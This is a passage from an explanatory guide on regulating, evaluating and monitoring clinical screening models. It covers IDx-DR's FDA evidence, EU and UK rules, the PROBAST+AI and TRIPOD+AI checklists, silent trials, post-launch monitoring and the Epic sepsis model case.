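IDx-DR is a useful example because it was the first of its kind and FDA published a summary of the evidence for it. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It is for adults who have diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy, and its output is a recommendation either to see an eye specialist or to be screened again in 12 months. FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018.

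The main study enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. A specialist reading centre established who had more than mild retinopathy, using more detailed images than the software received. The summary gives results for 819 people:

| | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

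Recall was 87%, specificity 90% and positive predictive value 73%. With 198 cases, the Wilson interval for recall runs from about 82% to 91%. The positive predictive value depends on prevalence, which was 24% in the study. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the condition, the same recall and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 48%.

This is much stronger evidence than a cross-validated score. The researchers tested the finished software on new patients, in the kind of clinic where it would be used, and compared its results with a reference standard that did not depend on whether the software had flagged anyone. They did not measure whether patients kept their sight, but that is easier to accept here than for many screening models, because earlier trials had already shown that treating retinopathy prevents blindness.

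Later devices could then be compared with IDx-DR. In 2020, the FDA cleared a second retinal system, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route.

### Changes agreed in advance

Device review assesses a product as it stands on one date, which suits a hip implant better than a model its maker wants to retrain every year. Significant changes normally need a new submission. Since 2022, US law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with the original application. According to *Regulatory and Policy Landscape*, a guide for academic medical centres, the plan specifies which changes the maker may make, how well the changed model must perform before release, and what monitoring will detect unintended effects.

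Suppose a company wants to retrain a diabetes model each year on recent records. Its plan might keep the inputs and intended patients the same, require a recall of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 70% on a separate test set, and limit how far calibration may drift in any large group. A retrained model that met these conditions could replace the old one without another submission. The plan would not cover using the model for teenagers if FDA had authorised it only for adults.

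The company should also add new test patients each year, because repeatedly using the same patients to pick the best retrained version would inflate the reported recall.

### European device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation includes prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make software a device. It has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review, so a model exempt in the US may need certification in the EU.

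Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher. Most models that select patients for a confirmatory test would probably be in class IIa or IIb. The maker also needs a clinical evaluation, which for software covers whether the output is associated with the disease, whether the software calculates the output correctly, and whether the software performs as intended in the target patients. A cross-validated AUROC helps show the association with the disease but is weak evidence of performance in the target patients.

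The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as managing the quality of training data, keeping records and designing for human oversight. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it, as they do for a class IIa screening model. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date these duties would start for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of technical standards, with 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the device rules applied to such models in December 2026, but the high-risk duties did not yet.

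### Two separate decisions in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the software as a medical device. It considers whether a product is safe and performs as its maker claims for the stated purpose. A separate body advises on whether to screen people.

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on whether to offer screening to a population. Under its criteria, which developed from those of Wilson and Jungner, there should be evidence from high-quality randomised trials that a programme reduces deaths or illness. The committee also weighs the harms, including overdiagnosis, and the cost.

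A model could therefore satisfy the MHRA years before anyone had enough evidence for a national programme. Researchers have test results for FIND-AF 2.0 from several countries, but not yet the kind of randomised trial the committee asks for.

The United States has a similar division. FDA authorises products, while the Preventive Services Task Force makes recommendations about screening. A company that advertises its model as "FDA cleared" is claiming only that the product has been authorised.

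### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Many screening models never become commercial products, such as those a university hospital trains on its own records and uses on its own patients. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes the researcher Gary Weissman as saying that most academic centres consider such systems exempt from FDA oversight because they believe the FDA oversees only firms that market across state lines.

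The exemption for decision support doesn't depend on who built the software. Its four criteria concern what the software does and who uses it, so a hospital's own X-ray model would fail the first criterion just as a company's would. The hospital would have to argue instead that it isn't marketing anything.

According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb argued in a 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article that Congress should create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, interviewed three experts, who supported the plan.

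Weissman and colleagues suggest copying the US rules for clinical laboratories (CLIA), which depend on how complex a test is and how much harm a wrong result could do. People can take a pregnancy test at home, while a complicated test needs trained staff and closer supervision. For screening models, this might mean light oversight for a short score that prompts a cheap blood test and much stricter oversight for a model that sends people for biopsies.

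In its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, UC San Diego asks for one approach to health AI tools, whether the developer is a record-system vendor, an AI company or a researcher. UC San Diego describes a sepsis model, used in several health systems, that performed poorly because it relied on orders for intravenous antibiotics. Doctors order these when they already suspect an infection, so the alert came too late to be much use. This is the leakage problem described earlier, and a hospital's own data scientists could make the same mistake as a vendor.

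Regulators could still reasonably treat a model differently while only one hospital uses it. The patients who supplied the training data resemble those who will be screened, and the staff can look up how each input was recorded. A full device application could also cost more than the hospital would recover from a model it does not sell. These arguments weaken once a second hospital adopts the model, because the first hospital's results may not hold there.

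European law already makes roughly this distinction. A health institution may make and use its own device without the usual certification, provided that it does not transfer the device to another legal entity and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. The US proposals would need a similar rule about transfer, or widely used software could avoid review by being classed as "hospital-built".

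### The case for and against lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that device regulation delays software and also makes it worse. In *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, contends that developers remove useful features, such as the specific probability of a predicted event, to avoid having their products classed as devices. If so, the rules make screening tools less useful, because a doctor who sees only "elevated risk" cannot compare the patient's risk with the level at which a test becomes worthwhile.

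Dreyer and Hillis (2026), doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, argue in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* that FDA's approach isn't keeping up with the technology. They say the agency's head began the year promising a more modern framework, but FDA defended the current system when a petition argued that it does not suit the next generation of AI.

Opponents reply that buyers know too little to protect themselves. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that US developers do not have to make any particular disclosures when they pitch tools to hospitals and insurers, and that they can disclaim liability in their licences. They therefore have little reason to reveal weaknesses. Experts convened by the medical journal *JAMA* recommended expanding FDA's oversight, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger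 Oversight* (2025). Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if not properly validated.

Some proposals would keep the checks but change when they happen. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* recommends retesting AI devices periodically after release, focusing on those whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Others would create regulatory sandboxes, where organisations can try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) asked the federal government for them, and *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that states are already setting them up. Brian Anderson, who heads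 the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle, ahead of policy, is a lack of proof that the tools work.

Postponing the evidence is reasonable only if someone later collects it, and the January 2026 guidance does not ensure this. For software covered by the guidance's discretion policy, FDA does not intend to enforce any requirement of device law, including review before sale and the duty to report harm. A risk score could therefore reach clinics without an FDA check or any enforced reporting afterwards. Congress has asked the agency whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use, but new powers would help little with products the agency has chosen not to regulate.

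The gap is more serious for screening tools because their errors are hard to notice. Someone who wrongly receives a low score may be diagnosed years later at another clinic, where nobody knows about the score. Waiting for reports of harm would miss most such errors, so there is a good case for requiring external validation before release, even if regulators relax the rest of the process.

Without that requirement, testing the model falls to the hospitals and clinics that buy it. Large academic centres may have the staff to test it on their own patients, but legal scholars cited in OR Manager (2025), a magazine for surgical managers, doubt that smaller community hospitals do.

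## What should a clinic check before and after it starts using a model?

Even a small clinic can do some of this testing itself, and the first part needs only the published paper.

### Three checklists for reading a paper

Before reading a model's paper, a clinician should write down whom the clinic would screen, which disease it would screen for, which follow-up test it would use, and how it chooses people for testing now. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting this way because a model built well for one purpose may not suit the clinic's purpose. For example, a sound model for identifying people with diagnosed diabetes is the wrong model for finding undiagnosed diabetes.

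Next, the clinic should check whether the paper contains the necessary facts. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. These include how and when the researchers measured each predictor, how they chose the threshold, and the full model or its code, without which nobody else can test the model. Researchers should also explain what to do when an input is missing or unreliable, and how much expertise users need.

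A complete report can still describe a bad study. Researchers who state that they chose the threshold on the test patients have followed the checklist, but their recall is still inflated. Collins and colleagues say that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality.

PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the quality of a model study, has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. Several questions cover faults described earlier, such as leakage, balancing without recalibration, and predictors that clinics would not have when they use the model. The clinician then rates the quality of development, the risk of bias in the test results, and how well the study matches the clinic's own purpose. A bad answer to one question does not automatically lead to a bad rating.

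A rating of low risk of bias means only that the reported figures are probably close to the truth. A model with an accurately measured AUROC of 0.60 could get that rating. A model that nobody has tested externally could also get it, because Moons and colleagues allow a low rating after internal validation alone if the dataset was large.

The third checklist, DECIDE-AI, is for the first small studies in which a model influences real care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They treat the staff who use the system as study participants, because an experienced nurse and a new doctor may respond differently to the same score. A comparison group is optional, since these studies are usually too small to show a benefit. Following DECIDE-AI therefore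 doesn't show that patients are better off or, as Vasey and colleagues note, that the study's methods were good.

### How well published models comply

Van de Putte and Speeckaert (2026), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, applied PROBAST+AI to 57 kidney disease studies and judged 49 to be at high risk of bias, seven at low risk and one unclear. Fewer than 10% of the studies included external validation. In 36 studies, the reviewers had serious concerns about whether the test data suited the model's intended use.

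Reviews in other fields suggest that papers often omit what a clinic most needs to know. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found that 28 studies of cancer patients followed, on average, 60% of the items in TRIPOD+AI and 23% of those on using the model, such as how to handle poor input data. Of 75 sepsis studies in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, 64 gave an AUROC, 38 reported calibration and only three reported a prospective test. None of the COVID-19 studies in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* justified its sample size.

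A well-reported study can still have weak methods. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition* reviewed five studies of knee replacement patients. Four were well reported, but all five were at high risk of bias. The reviewers marked down every study partly for using past records, which would count against nearly all screening models. A clinic should read the reasons for a risk-of-bias rating as well as the rating, because some reviewers are much stricter than others.

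### What clinicians ask for

In an American Medical Association survey published in 2025, nearly half of the doctors named stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI tools. More than four in five wanted a channel for feedback, privacy assurances and a good fit with their record system. The survey covered all kinds of AI tools, including those that write notes, so it is only a rough guide to what doctors want from a screening model.

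Experts disagree about whether clinicians also need to understand how a model reached its result. Some of the experts Vasey and colleagues consulted thought this would increase trust, while others argued that a result can be useful without an explanation. DECIDE-AI has no item on explanations or trust because there is no accepted way to measure them. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues put more weight on evidence of performance in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026). They want external validation, calibration near the threshold that doctors will use, and an open statement of how the model trades missed cases against false alarms.

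### Inputs, capacity and invitations

The clinic then has to find out whether the model can run on the clinic's own records. For each input, someone should check where the value comes from, whether it is available when the model runs, and what units it is in. A model that runs before an appointment can't use a blood result that arrives the next day. A normal creatinine result might appear as 1.0 in one laboratory's system, which uses mg/dL, and 88 in another's, which uses µmol/L. A model built for mg/dL would treat the 88 as extreme kidney failure.

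Missing diagnoses are harder to spot. FIND-AF 2.0 uses the presence or absence of ten conditions, so a patient whose records never arrived from a previous practice looks the same as one who has none of them. Comparing the model's inputs with the full charts of 100 randomly chosen patients would reveal many of these problems in a few days.

The clinic should next check whether it has enough appointments to test the people the model flags. In the example of 10,000 adults, the model flags 3,275 people. If 60% of them attend, the clinic needs 1,965 confirmatory tests. These would take 49 weeks at 40 appointments a week, or nearly two years at 20. The clinic can raise the threshold or send invitations in weekly batches, starting with the people who have the highest scores. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), a moderately accurate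 model can be valuable if it safely directs scarce tests to the people who need them most.

The schedule for running a model also affects which patients it reaches. At Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, a model described in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* scores each morning's cardiology outpatients for their risk of death or an unplanned hospital stay within two years. Scoring people who already have an appointment spreads out the work, and a doctor is there to discuss the result if the hospital later decides to use it. Screening this way would miss people who rarely see a doctor, who may be the most likely to have undiagnosed disease.

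The clinic also needs someone to manage the list of flagged people. That person removes those for whom testing makes no sense, sends the invitations, follows up with people who don't reply and makes sure every positive test leads to an appointment. At three minutes a record, checking the 944 people flagged in the PULsE-AI trial would take about 47 hours.

### When staff trust a low score too much

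People tend to accept a computer's output even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. In screening, the most dangerous form is probably false reassurance. Suppose a patient complains of thirst and weight loss, both signs of diabetes, but has a low score. The model used age, weight and past illnesses, but not the new symptoms. If the doctor skips the blood test because of the score, the patient is worse off than if the clinic had no model.

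In the running example, 75 of the 6,725 unflagged people have the disease, or about 1 in 90. If doctors would have tested 20 of those 75 that year because of symptoms, but skip half of those tests because of the low scores, ten people get a later diagnosis. A clinic that follows up only flagged people would never detect these delays.

As a safeguard, a clinic can hide low scores or display "not selected for screening" instead of "low risk", with a reminder to test anyone who has symptoms. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends studying automation bias and how often doctors override the model once they can see its output. Doctors may also fail to act on the output, as happened with many of the positive results in the EAGLE trial.

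### A silent trial, step by step

In a silent trial, a clinic runs the model on live patients without showing its output to the staff who treat them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as testing in the intended setting without affecting care. For a screening model, it could go as follows:

1. Freeze the model, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs.
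2. Agree in writing what results would justify launch, and what results would stop the project.
3. Connect the model to the live records and score each patient at the planned moment.
4. Store every score with its date and inputs, where the treating staff cannot see it.
5. Find out later who had the disease.
6. Compare the results with the agreed limits.

For illustration, a clinic might set these limits: the model can score at least 98% of patients, it flags between 28% and 38% of them, and the number of cases is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the number predicted. A clinic short of appointments would need a tighter limit on the share flagged.

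The fifth step is the hardest because doctors still test only some patients. Measuring recall properly would again require testing a random sample of people, which goes beyond a silent trial and needs the patients' consent.

London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model scored 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, each at the time of admission. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays month by month. A length of stay is usually known within weeks, but checking a five-year forecast of diabetes this way would take five years.

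*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* gives fuller results for a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It ran silently from May to July 2025 on 884 notes, making 36 judgements about each. Human reviewers then checked the answers:

| What the system judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Presence of six side effects, overall | F1 score of 0.76 |
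| Easiest side effect (thyroid inflammation) | F1 score of 0.81 |
| Hardest side effect (lung inflammation) | F1 score of 0.71 |
| Severity, whole note correct | 549 of 884 notes (62%) |
| Cause, whole note correct | 771 of 884 notes (87%) |

The system performed worse than it had on past notes, which the paper attributes to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients. A silent trial should reveal this kind of drop before anyone relies on the system. But an F1 score of 0.76 could mean a recall anywhere from 61% to 100%, so a screening clinic should report recall and positive predictive value separately.

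*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can reveal technical failures but can't directly show whether a system saves time or changes decisions, because nobody is using the output. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run these trials in very different ways and have no clear guidelines to follow. A vendor's statement that its model "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without the protocol and the limits.

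### Monitoring with few cases

After launch, a clinic has to keep checking, because patients, laboratory methods and record systems change. The difficulty is that one clinic sees few cases. Suppose it scores 500 new people a month, 25 of whom have the disease. With the recall, specificity and attendance used above, a typical month would look like this:

| What to track | How often to review it | Typical month |
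|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs | Daily | Close to the level in the silent trial |
| Share of people flagged | Weekly | 164 of 500 (33%) |
| Attendance for the test | Monthly | 98 of 164 (60%) |
| Positive predictive value | Every three months | 13 of 98 (13%) |
| Calibration, and results in each group | Yearly | Too few cases to judge |

With only 13 confirmed cases, the 95% interval for that month's positive predictive value runs from about 8% to 21%, so the clinic would not notice a fall from 13% to 10%. After a year, it would have about 156 confirmed cases and an interval of 11% to 15%, and the same fall would be fairly clear. For an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of the patients, a year would bring only about 16 cases. Clinics that use the same model can learn much more by pooling their results.

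The share of patients flagged is a better early warning because the clinic can measure it without waiting for diagnoses. It would normally vary by about four percentage points either way from month to month. If it jumped from 33% to 50%, something would almost certainly have changed, and the inputs would be the first thing to check.

Recall is the hardest figure to monitor. If the clinic tested 100 randomly chosen unflagged people a month, it would find about one case. Some of this testing is still worthwhile, perhaps shared among several clinics, because it is the only direct way to estimate how many people the model misses.

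A clinic that tells patients their risk should check calibration even if the AUROC looks stable, because calibration worsened more than ranking in several of the external tests described earlier. Cabitza and colleagues, however, call calibration more robust and transportable than measures such as positive predictive value.

### How a model changes its own test data

Using a model changes the records the clinic later relies on to evaluate or retrain it. Suppose the clinic screens the 10,000 adults, and 60% of the 3,275 people flagged come for the test. Suppose also that ordinary care diagnoses one in five of the remaining cases, whether or not the model flagged them.

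| | In reality | According to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Disease among flagged people | 425 of 3,275 (13%) | 289 of 3,275 (8.8%) |
| Disease among unflagged people | 75 of 6,725 (1.1%) | 15 of 6,725 (0.2%) |
| How much more common it is among flagged people | About 12 times | About 40 times |
| Recall | 85% | 95% |

This is verification bias again, and retraining can make it worse. These records make the disease look rare among people like those the old model missed, so a new version trained on the records will give such people even lower scores. Fewer of them will then be tested, and the next set of records will make the low scores look correct.

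With forecasts, treatment has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a drug halved the heart attack rate among people with a 20% risk. A model retrained on those outcomes, without information about the drug, would put their risk at 10%. If the clinic treated only people above 15%, it would stop offering them the drug, and their risk would return to 20%.

To avoid this, the clinic should record who was invited, tested and treated, and why. It should also keep the data from before launch, when the model had not yet influenced anyone's care. It also helps to test a random sample of unflagged people and to invite people in random order, as described earlier.

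### Repairing, retraining or withdrawing a model

What to do about a problem depends on its cause:

| What the clinic finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| An input is missing or has changed units | Stop scoring, repair the data feed and rescore the people affected |
| The model flags more people than the clinic can test | Raise the threshold or invite people in order of risk |
| Ranking is still good, but predicted risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
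| Ranking has worsened, and case mix does not explain it | Retrain, then run another silent trial |
| Patients are being harmed, or a simpler rule works as well | Withdraw the model |

Recalibration needs far fewer cases than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers. But before lowering the predicted risks, the clinic should make sure that they don't look too high because of treatment. If the model is a commercial product, the manufacturer will usually have to make the change, and a large change may need regulatory approval.

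Before launch, the clinic needs a plan for withdrawing the model, including who can switch it off and how the clinic will choose people for testing afterwards. It also needs to reassess anyone who received a low score from a faulty version, because otherwise nobody will contact them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so hospitals have few examples to learn from.

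In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model, made by the record-system company Epic, was raising false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

The sepsis model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on Michigan patients admitted in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63 and a recall of 33% at the threshold examined. Monitoring that only compared each month with the last could have missed a problem that was already there. A silent trial with agreed limits would have had a good chance of catching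 it before launch.
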